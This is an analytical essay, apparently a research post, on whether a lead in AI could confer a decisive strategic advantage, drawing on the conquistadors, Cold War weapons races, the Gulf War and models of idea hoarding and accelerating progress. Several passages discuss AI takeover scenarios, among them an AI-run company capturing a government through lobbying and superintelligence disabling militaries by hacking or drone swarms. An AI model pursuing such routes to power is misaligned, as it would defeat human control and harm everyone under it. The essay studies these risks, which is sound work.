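4. AI many levels ahead can do things that the defenders' AI can neither anticipate nor counter.
5. So a decisive strategic advantage requires a wide gap, whatever level the leader has reached.

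The figure of fifteen levels is an illustration, since the levels aren't tied to any test score or length of time. If each level took six months, level 15 would be seven and a half years behind level 30. If each took a week, it would be less than four months behind.

They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used across the whole economy, to show why a one-step lead might not be enough. Judging by that history, a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. The leader might therefore need a lead large enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. They doubt that anyone will get so far ahead, partly because rivals can steal the leader's models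 or sabotage its data centers.

One objection is that an intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, and that a decisive advantage requires one agent, such as a government, to stay in control of the leading systems. This is a good reason for a government not to want an intelligence explosion, but not a good reason to think nobody would gain the advantage, because the AI itself might.

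The view that only a wide gap would be decisive is also a weaker argument against racing than they suggest. In their table of payoffs, doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same value each side gets if neither races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, racing is still never the worse choice, because it has the same value as holding back if the rival holds back, and a value of 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their other claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

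### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The best argument that a slight edge could be enough draws on three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo used them in 2020 to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized its emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him, then ruled through puppets. In 1506 Afonso, a Portuguese commander, helped his king plan to control Indian Ocean trade by taking its strategic ports. By 1513 he had done it, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted that a third case like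 the first two would exist and then looked for it, which makes cherry-picking less of a worry.

The conquerors' weapons were better than their opponents', but did not make them invincible. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave the same year, says they mostly fought with swords because their guns took two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the conquerors' advantage came from skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained by experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and expert training in using it, would have conquered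 Mexico.

In a talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror beats or wins over one rival, adds that rival's forces to his own, and moves on to the next, so he only needs an advantage over the next opponent. From their equipment alone, Kokotajlo would have guessed that the conquistadors could beat a force ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times larger. He concludes that an AI might be able to take over without new physical technology, using only better software for tasks such as piloting drones, analysing intelligence and persuading people.

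Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. The objection is fair for Pizarro, since the Incas were in the middle of a plague and a civil war when he arrived. It is weaker for Cortés. According to Kokotajlo, smallpox came with a Spanish force sent to arrest him, spread after he had taken the emperor hostage and been driven out of the capital, and killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

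Cortés's reliance on local allies is a bigger difficulty for the analogy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The armies were roughly equal in size, so Spanish skill and equipment only had to tip a fairly even fight. Kokotajlo replies that an AI would find human allies too, and it probably would. But Cortés's allies resented Aztec rule and couldn't know that the Spanish would later break their treaties with them. Governments choosing sides in an AI race can learn from that history and may be more wary.

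The Aztecs and Incas had also never seen steel armor, horses or gunpowder, and they badly misjudged the Spanish. After a few years of Spanish rule, Manco Inca, one of Pizarro's puppet rulers, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital. A rival one level behind in AI would be much harder to surprise, since it would be building similar systems itself.

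For these reasons the cases are better evidence about resources than about capability. They show that a tiny force can beat a vast one, which seriously undermines the view that the leader must out-produce the world, but not that it can do so against an opponent with nearly the same technology. Afonso came closest to facing such an opponent, and he took ports rather than empires. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, use the same history to illustrate a wide gap, comparing a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish facing the Aztecs.

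### Two test cases

Suppose a country is six months ahead and its AI finds a way to disable its rivals' data centers. On the absolute-threshold view, this could be enough to win if the rivals can't repair the damage in time. On the gap view, a six-month lead isn't decisive, but the attack might make the lead decisive by stopping the rivals' progress while the leader's continues. If each level takes six months and the nearest rival is one level behind, the leader would have to keep that rival's data centers shut for seven years to open a fifteen-level gap. If the leader's own progress sped up tenfold, the shutdown would have to last a little over eight months.

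On the no-threshold view, the leader would be able to disable some data centers before it could disable all of them, and rivals would notice and prepare. Yudkowsky's example of the hidden AI is a good reply, because a country that could disable only 95 percent of its rivals' data centers might well do nothing, for fear of what they would do with the rest, and then nobody would get a warning. But the rivals' best response might not involve AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries falling behind could attack the leader's data centers with missiles. Disabling rivals' data centers could therefore be decisive against a company but fail against a nuclear-armed state.

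Suppose both sides have the same weapons, chips and hacking tools, and the leader's only edge is that its AI plans somewhat better. On the absolute-threshold view, there is no reason to expect the leader to win unless better planning uncovers a move that nobody can counter. On the gap view, a slight edge isn't enough, but a very large one might be, as when a chess master beats a beginner who has the same pieces. On the no-threshold view, rivals would learn from the leader's successes.

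Kokotajlo's account of conquest suggests that even a slight edge in planning could be enough if the leader can use it many times. Probability theorists have a simple model for this, called gambler's ruin. Say the leader owns 10 of the world's 1,000 units of resources and fights for one unit at a time, with probability $p$ of winning each fight. Its chance of ending up with everything is

$$P = \frac{1 - r^{10}}{1 - r^{1000}}, \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

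In this model, a leader with a 55 percent chance of winning each battle takes over the world 87 percent of the time. If its chance of winning each battle is exactly 50 percent, it takes over only 1 percent of the time, which equals its original share. So an edge that would barely matter in one battle can be decisive over a long series of them, without a wide gap or any threshold.

The model's result depends on rivals fighting separately and never improving. But the contest lasts about 8,600 fights on average, which gives them plenty of time to join forces and improve. If they caught up in planning early on, the leader's chance of winning would fall back to about its share of resources at that point. A leader with only a slight edge in planning would do best against many small opponents who don't talk to each other. Cortés was roughly in that position, but America and China are unlikely to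 be.

### What observation would tell the views apart

The views differ on what happens when both sides improve and the gap stays the same. Researchers could test this by having each new generation of AI attack computer networks defended by earlier generations, or fight simulated wars against them.

| View | Leader stays one level ahead as both sides improve | Leader is fifteen levels ahead | Defenders get more time to adapt |
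|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | Success jumps to near certainty at some level | Leader wins if it is past the threshold and the defenders are not | Makes little difference past the threshold |
| Gap | Leader never has more than a modest edge | Leader nearly always wins | Helps only if the gap is small |
| No threshold | Leader never has more than a modest edge | Leader wins at first | Leader's advantage shrinks |

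The first column separates the absolute-threshold view from the other two, and the last column separates the gap view from the no-threshold view. If one generation of AI suddenly beat its immediate predecessor almost every time, even after the defenders had months to prepare, that would be strong evidence for a threshold in that kind of contest. It would not show whether the same system could defeat a government that has other ways of fighting back.

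Smooth results would be weaker evidence against a threshold, because it could lie just above the best system tested. Events outside the laboratory might also provide evidence. Issawiki quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that humanity will confront high-level AI before weaker AI has become potentially decisive in the hands of "ingenious, well-resourced human actors". If Drexler is right, governments should see rivals gaining strategic advantages from weaker systems and have time to respond, but if Yudkowsky is right, they may see very little until it is too late. Whoever has the most capable system would probably be the first to discover a threshold, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

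## How far apart rivals were in past technology races

The lead an AI developer can get depends on how quickly its rivals follow. The usual evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the same weapons and rockets.

### Six superpower races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates how many months the slower superpower trailed the leader in each of six technologies that both thought strategically important. He calls the figures very approximate and notes that they depend on how one defines an equivalent capability. His dates are correct, but choosing a different milestone can change a lag a great deal.

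| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag | Lag by a different milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | 49 months (first working reactor) |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months (to a Soviet test in August 1953) |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | – |
| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months (human in orbit) |
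| Long-range missile in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | USSR ahead by 15 months (full-range test) |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads in service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | About 60 months (first flight tests) |

Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviets tested a bomb that got some of its power from fusion, but his 36-month gap runs to 1955, when they tested one that got most of its power that way. For long-range missiles, which country was ahead depends on the milestone. The Soviets flew one over its full range more than a year before the Americans did, but the Americans were the first to put one into service.

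Bostrom concludes that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last. But half the lags in his list are four months or less, and the other half are three years or more. The short lags are all in rocketry and are nearly a single case, because versions of one Soviet rocket, the R-7, launched the first satellite, carried the first person into space and served as the first Soviet long-range missile.

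The list also gives the lag only for the second country. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen and China nineteen. China put a person in space 42 years after the Soviet Union did. In earlier centuries, even the second country could take a very long time. By Bostrom's dates, China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese. He infers that lags have shrunk as knowledge has spread faster.

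### Why the Soviet bomb took four years

The Soviet Union had excellent spies in the American bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Secret papers may also have left in wartime cargo bound for the Soviet Union. *Notes on Dark Sun*, notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, describes an American officer named Jordan who inspected these shipments and said he found copies of secret State Department reports and a map marked "Oak Ridge", where the Americans were enriching uranium.

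Even so, the Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946, 49 months after the Americans, and were still 49 months behind when they tested their first bomb. Getting from the reactor to the bomb took the Americans 31 months and the Soviets 32. Fuchs's information probably saved the Soviets from some expensive mistakes, and historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two, but it couldn't supply uranium or plutonium. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers and plant operators, and a stolen design replaces very little of their work.

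Most of the Soviet Union's four-year lag behind the United States in testing an atomic bomb came from starting late. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later. The Soviet Union had a small wartime project, but Stalin made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test came 48 months after that. Measured from these dates, the later start accounts for three of the four years. The other year is the extra time the Soviets took, mostly before their first reactor was running, when they were severely short of uranium.

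Hiroshima removed the biggest uncertainty about the atomic bomb, whether it would work. Bostrom points out that demonstrating an invention encourages others to develop it, and that the fear of falling behind makes them hurry. So a leading country that uses a new weapon shortens its own lead. The Americans also misjudged how much of their lead was left. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the following month.

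The same causes explain the other lags fairly well. Both superpowers began their rocket programmes at about the same time, with captured German missiles and engineers, and neither got far ahead. Missiles with several warheads needed compact electronics and very accurate guidance, and the weaker Soviet electronics industry probably explains much of the five-year lag.

### What the American monopoly was worth

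The United States' four-year nuclear monopoly was a long lead by the standards of AI, and people still disagree about whether it was decisive. Bostrom thinks the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have gained one, during the monopoly and for a while afterward. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, goes further and thinks the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, but admits to not knowing the history well.

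The early American nuclear arsenal was tiny. In mid-1947 it held 13 bombs, most of them about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The gap in usable weapons was much wider after the American monopoly ended than for most of the time it lasted. The time lead began with the first successful test, but the capability gap depended on how fast American factories could produce bombs.

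The United States once tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into a permanent settlement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs and placed nuclear technology under a United Nations agency, with no vetoes for countries that broke the rules. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused. In 1948, still without a bomb, he blockaded West Berlin. The blockade failed, but the American monopoly hadn't deterred him from trying it. These events suggest that an unused lead gives little bargaining power when the other side doubts that the leader will use it, though they don't show what an all-out American attack would have achieved.

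### A lead of decades: the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as an example of a technological lead that clearly won a war. It puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times the strength of a dug-in defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

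Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. That conclusion depends on how much faster weapons would improve with superintelligence.

The figure of 20 to 30 years is rough because the lead depends on whether one compares each side's best equipment or what most of its soldiers used. Many Iraqi tanks were T-55s, which the Soviet Union introduced in the late 1950s, or Chinese relatives of them. The T-55 was nearly 30 years older than the newest American tank in the war, but Iraq's best tank, the T-72, was only about 12 years older.

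Technology may also not have been the main cause. The political scientist Stephen Biddle emphasizes doctrine and tactics in explaining this war. Iraqi units often sat behind piles of loose sand, which showed where they were and didn't stop a shell, and they posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. American crews had trained for years in realistic mock battles. The US Marines fought mostly in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960, and also lost very few, which is hard to explain if newer tanks won the war. In Biddle's account, better weapons mattered because they inflicted heavy losses when the Iraqis made mistakes that a well-trained army would not have made.

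Other historians stress the five weeks of bombing before the ground war, or the Iraqi army's exhaustion after eight years of war with Iran. Many Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered as soon as they could. Air power was partly a technological advantage, so the bombing explanation overlaps with Aschenbrenner's, but a motivated army might have held out longer under the same bombs.

The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of a couple of decades, combined with much better training, can destroy an army in open desert. We can't tell from it whether a lead of ten years would have been enough, or whether 20 would have been against equally skilled soldiers. The coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

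### Shorter leads at sea

In some naval cases, a much shorter lead seems to have mattered. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, writes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that one new ship could defeat the entire combined fleet of the old type. He writes that these ships were obsolete about a decade later, and that the British battleship Dreadnought eventually made its predecessors obsolete too. He uses this to argue that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could conquer it, though he says he is no historian.

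A battle in the American Civil War comes closest to his description. On the afternoon of 8 March 1862, the Confederate ironclad Virginia had an overwhelming advantage over the Union's wooden warships and destroyed two of them, while their shots bounced off its armour. The Union's own ironclad, the Monitor, arrived that night, and the two ironclads fought to a draw the next day.

Leads were longer in peacetime, but the leaders gained little from them. France launched the first seagoing ironclad, the Gloire, in November 1859. Britain launched the larger and faster Warrior 13 months later and, with more shipyards and more iron, soon outbuilt the French. Better ships didn't guarantee victory either. At the battle of Lissa in 1866, an Italian fleet with 12 ironclads lost to an Austrian fleet with seven, which had a far bolder commander and better-prepared crews.

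Britain completed the Dreadnought in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually carried four. Germany completed its first comparable ship in October 1909, 34 months later. Britain had the most to lose from the change, since it owned the largest fleet of older battleships. By 1914 both countries had more than a dozen of these ships, and when their fleets met at Jutland in 1916, neither destroyed the other.

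Kokotajlo is therefore roughly right that new ships could make old ones nearly useless, though a single ship could hardly have sunk every old one before running out of shells. But no leader had enough new ships to exploit this advantage before its main rival had some too. A warship took a year or more to build, so both sides needed much of the lag to build a fleet.

### Technologies that spread slowly

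AI is more like electricity, which found uses in every industry and every branch of the armed forces, than like bombs or battleships, which each do one job. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines such general-purpose technologies by their room for continual improvement, their wide range of uses, and their dependence on other inventions that build on them. It argues that, because of this dependence, their large military effects arrive decades after the first invention and favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

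Electricity is the main example of slow adoption. Inventors had produced a practical generator by the early 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899, and the full gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after firms had rebuilt their factories around the new motors. Armed forces were also slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains didn't want anyone on land giving them orders at sea. Radar depended on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but it didn't become important until the Second World War.

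Electricity mostly provided communication, better aiming and more production, rather than the army-killing rays that popular writers had first predicted. The Dreadnought's long-range gunnery relied on electrical systems that let officers direct all its big guns together. Britain had 154 military aircraft at the start of the First World War, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end.

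Ding and Dafoe use Russia to show that a country could invent a military use for electricity and still fail to build on it. The Russian military was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to follow up. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They compare this with the submarine, a weapon that had few other uses and depended much less on the rest of the economy. By 1913 all the leading navies had large submarine fleets.

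Some political scientists, including Daniel Drezner, think general-purpose technologies narrow military gaps rather than widen them, because private companies develop these technologies and sell them widely. This may be true of buying the equipment. Any army could buy a generator, but its country needed many electricians to wire ships, retrain soldiers and run electrified arms factories.

If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model would be weak evidence of military strength, because neither side would have reorganised its forces around the model. But a country that adopts AI much better than its rivals could keep its lead for decades. In 1991, Iraq was behind in computers and sensors. It could buy foreign weapons but had no industry to support them.

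The main reason to doubt the comparison is that AI could do some of the slow work itself, such as training staff or writing the software that connects it to older equipment. That would shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled people, but it would do less to overcome resistance from officers who feared for their authority. According to Ding and Dafoe, it took a world war, acts of Congress and presidential orders to make the US Navy change, which also suggests that countries can adopt technology faster when they feel threatened.

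### How far these cases apply to AI

Bostrom's sample has only six races, and he chose them because both superpowers cared about them. The lags are therefore shorter than they would be in a random set of military technologies, since a rival that is trying hard catches up sooner. Stealth aircraft, for example, entered service in the United States in 1983 and in China, the next country to field them, in 2017. The short lags are the better guide if AI becomes the main contest between the great powers, but the lag could be much longer if one side underestimates AI for years, as the Soviet leadership underestimated the bomb until 1945.

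The wars probably overstate the value of a lead, because people remember the Gulf War and the Virginia for how easily the better technology won. Someone who started with wars the better-equipped side lost, such as Vietnam, would conclude that a lead of decades is worth little. A fair test would include every war between sides with measurably different technology. Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600 comes closer to that, and it did not find technology as important as the recent literature had suggested.

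Most of the cases also involve heavy industry, while software needs no new shipyards, though training a frontier model needs enormous numbers of chips. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI. Academics published two of the main ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known them since the early 1970s. Their lead lasted several years because nobody outside knew there was a race. An AI company that kept its best system secret might hold a similar lead, although its rivals today know what it is trying to build.

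The expected lead also depends on the number of competitors. Bostrom suggests modelling their finishing times as draws from a bell curve. If the standard deviation is a year, two competitors will finish about 14 months apart on average. With ten competitors, the average gap between the first two is about six months, and with a hundred it is about four. Historical races between two superpowers may therefore overstate the lead that one of a dozen AI companies can expect, but they may be a reasonable guide to a race between two countries.

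In Grace's notes, Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, because their owners gain more by selling them than by keeping them. It is therefore hard to learn from history what a leader could achieve if it attempted conquest. The colonial powers did attempt it, with great success, against societies far behind them in industry, and Kokotajlo thinks any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had stood aside.

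Germany in 1939 is the closest example of a country using a short lead against its equals. It had rearmed a few years before Britain and France, and Hitler had told his commanders in 1937 that they must act by 1943–45 because the lead would not last. German forces conquered Poland in five weeks and France in six, although many French tanks were at least as good as theirs. Kokotajlo guesses that in 1941 the Axis was about 300 Elo points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which implies a 15 percent chance of winning.

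## What a lead in months is worth when progress speeds up

Kokotajlo's guess about the Axis is one of several ratings he gave to countries, some from different decades. He rated 1939 Germany about 400 points above Poland, which implies a 91 percent chance of winning, and about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He asks readers to imagine all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910 and the havoc it would cause. He concludes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of everyone else, so he asks whether faster progress would make a shorter lead enough.

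### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that a gradual takeoff rules out a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive advantage. His argument runs as follows:

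1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the rest of the world.
2. When progress speeds up, the time lead needed for conquest shrinks in proportion.
3. So if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) would be enough.
4. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could easily have one.
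5. The leader could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its ideas.
6. So one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

There is little evidence that faster progress makes each year of lead worth more. Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year lead was probably not enough to give a decisive strategic advantage during most of human history, but was enough after industrialisation. This fits the premise, but it compares only two periods, and nobody has tested his claim about either one.

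Kokotajlo had two reasons for thinking that a company could hoard ideas for years. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he did not expect to speed up nearly as much as research. The company also wouldn't need to sell its inventions immediately, because investors or a parent company could support it. DeepMind's parent, for example, was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. England passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its technology at home, but they failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

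Critics objected that in an economy growing as fast as he assumes, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor next to rivals that sold their inventions and reinvested the profits, and so would its backers. The company could avoid this by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

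### Whether the leader must out-invent everyone else

People often told Kokotajlo that one project could pull ahead of the whole world only by inventing faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards each idea it finds. Every project can use its own hoard and all published ideas, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to work with.

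Suppose there are a hundred projects. The leader finds 12 ideas in a year and publishes none of them, while the other 99 find ten each and publish half. The leader can use 507 ideas and each rival can use 500. The leader is ahead although it found only 12 of the year's 1,002 ideas.

This answers the objection as stated, but a lead of seven ideas in 500 is tiny. Kokotajlo expected it to grow, because a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. The rivals in this example would also have 990 ideas if they pooled their hoards.

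He imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff, with huge investments or after nationalisation. In his scenario, the front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which requires a pace 30 to 300 times faster. At the speeds he assumes elsewhere, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

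### Ideas and clock time

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that his fifth premise, about keeping the lead, rested on a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts how many more ideas the leader has, and the other is the time lead. They are related by

$$\text{time lead} = \frac{\text{the leader's extra ideas}}{\text{ideas the follower gains per year}}$$

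A leader who is ten ideas ahead is a year ahead if the follower gains ten ideas a year. If the whole field speeds up and the follower gains a hundred ideas a year, the same ten ideas are a lead of about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to be a hundred ideas ahead.

The required lead doesn't shrink when we count it in ideas, which undermines the 2019 argument. At ten ideas a year, the 30-year lead that could have been enough to conquer the industrial world is 300 ideas. When progress is ten times faster, the required lead is three years, which is still 300 ideas. A company that is three years ahead before the speed-up has a lead of only 30 ideas. It must increase that lead tenfold while everyone speeds up, which Kokotajlo thinks is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

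Whether the leader can do this depends on where its new ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the follower repeats the leader's progress some time later. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on a highway on-ramp. If each car takes ten seconds to reach 30 metres a second, and the second starts three seconds after the first, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second starts and 90 metres apart when both are at full speed. The second car is still three seconds behind.

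Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research. Kokotajlo likens this to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Say that after the speed-up, both companies get 90 ideas a year from public research, and each year the follower finds 10 of its own and the leader finds 11. A leader that started 10 ideas ahead, which used to be a year's lead, is 15 ideas ahead after five years. The follower now gains 15 ideas in less than eight weeks.

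In the discussion under the review, one reader asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that he would like to see whether the number of years needed for dominance has fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year. Nobody there had such data. Another reader pointed out that researchers find the easy ideas in a field first, so fields advance in bursts and projects that specialise will end up ahead in different fields. That reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. Counting ideas gives each one equal weight, so it could miss a tall advantage.

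Kokotajlo now thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the progress, but he gave two ways it could still happen. The first is that a major country could pull ahead. Christiano also thinks this is plausible, and he expects it to take less and less time as progress accelerates. The second is that a large share of the research could take place inside one company. Kokotajlo guesses that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if the company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagines the company, probably already taken over by AIs, using lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology to take over the United States government rather than fight it.

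The 30 percent figure is a judgement, and whether it holds depends on how fast progress is. Suppose a leader starts ten ideas ahead, gets 70 percent of its new ideas from public research and finds the other 30 percent itself. Its follower finds a third as many of its own. If progress is ten times faster than before, the leader gains 20 ideas a year on the follower and needs 14 and a half years to be 300 ahead. If progress is a hundred times faster, it needs less than a year and a half. These numbers leave out the extra discoveries that having more ideas makes possible, so they probably understate how fast the leader would pull ahead.

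Kokotajlo still expects leaks to speed up less than research does, so he thinks a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. He also says he has become less interested in who could dominate the world and more interested in when people will lose the ability to prevent AI from causing a disaster.

### How a fixed lead becomes a wide gap

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could be decisive, because during a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. This argument avoids Kokotajlo's mistake because it doesn't require the leader's time lead to grow, or even its lead in ideas to start out large. Aschenbrenner thinks merely possessing the first superintelligent systems might be enough, before anyone deploys them widely, because they could shut down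 an opponent's military by hacking or direct small drone swarms against its leaders.

Whether the capability gap widens depends on the shape of the leader's progress. Let the leader's capability double every $D$ months and let the follower repeat the same path $\tau$ months later. At any moment the leader's capability is $2^{\tau/D}$ times the follower's:

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
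|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If AI capability doubles at a steady rate, a leader who is a fixed number of months ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. The ratio grows only if the doublings speed up, as they would in an intelligence explosion. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and a follower takes the same path six months behind. The leader is then 3.4 times as capable as the follower after seven months, 14 times after 13 months and 480 times after 15 and a half months.

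This model predicts infinite capability in month 16, so something would have to slow the leader before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. If the leader's progress then levelled off, the follower would level off at the same height six months later. The leader would have months at most to use the huge gap. Hacking might be quick enough, but building an army of robots probably wouldn't be.

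While progress is accelerating, the gap in capability between the leader and the others would grow, but the lead in time need not. This complicates one claim of the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues describe its adherents as believing that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. They also quote a prediction from an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. For that to happen, followers would have to progress more slowly than the leaders did at the same stage, perhaps because they have fewer chips.

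But public research would matter less in an intelligence explosion. If a company's own AI does most of its research and the company keeps the results secret, the wind in Kokotajlo's image drops and the two cars stay the same time apart. So Aschenbrenner's scenario is most plausible for companies or countries that have automated their research and can keep secrets. He doubts that American AI companies can currently keep theirs.

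His claim about a lead of months also requires much faster progress than his claim about a lead of years. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century taking less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the speed, the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf War become two or three years, which fits his estimate that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be decisive. But six months at that speed is only five years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between American forces in 1986 and 1991. For a six-month lead to be as decisive as the Gulf War lead, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal, unless the leader could win by hacking alone.

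Aschenbrenner thinks the leader may also need to slow down during the intelligence explosion, for example by six months, to make sure its systems are safe. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, and he expects it to race on regardless.

### What six months is worth at the current pace

The most widely used measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For years this length doubled about every seven months, or 210 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

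Estimates of the doubling time have since become shorter. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after METR revised its method in 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete now grows about tenfold a year, or doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

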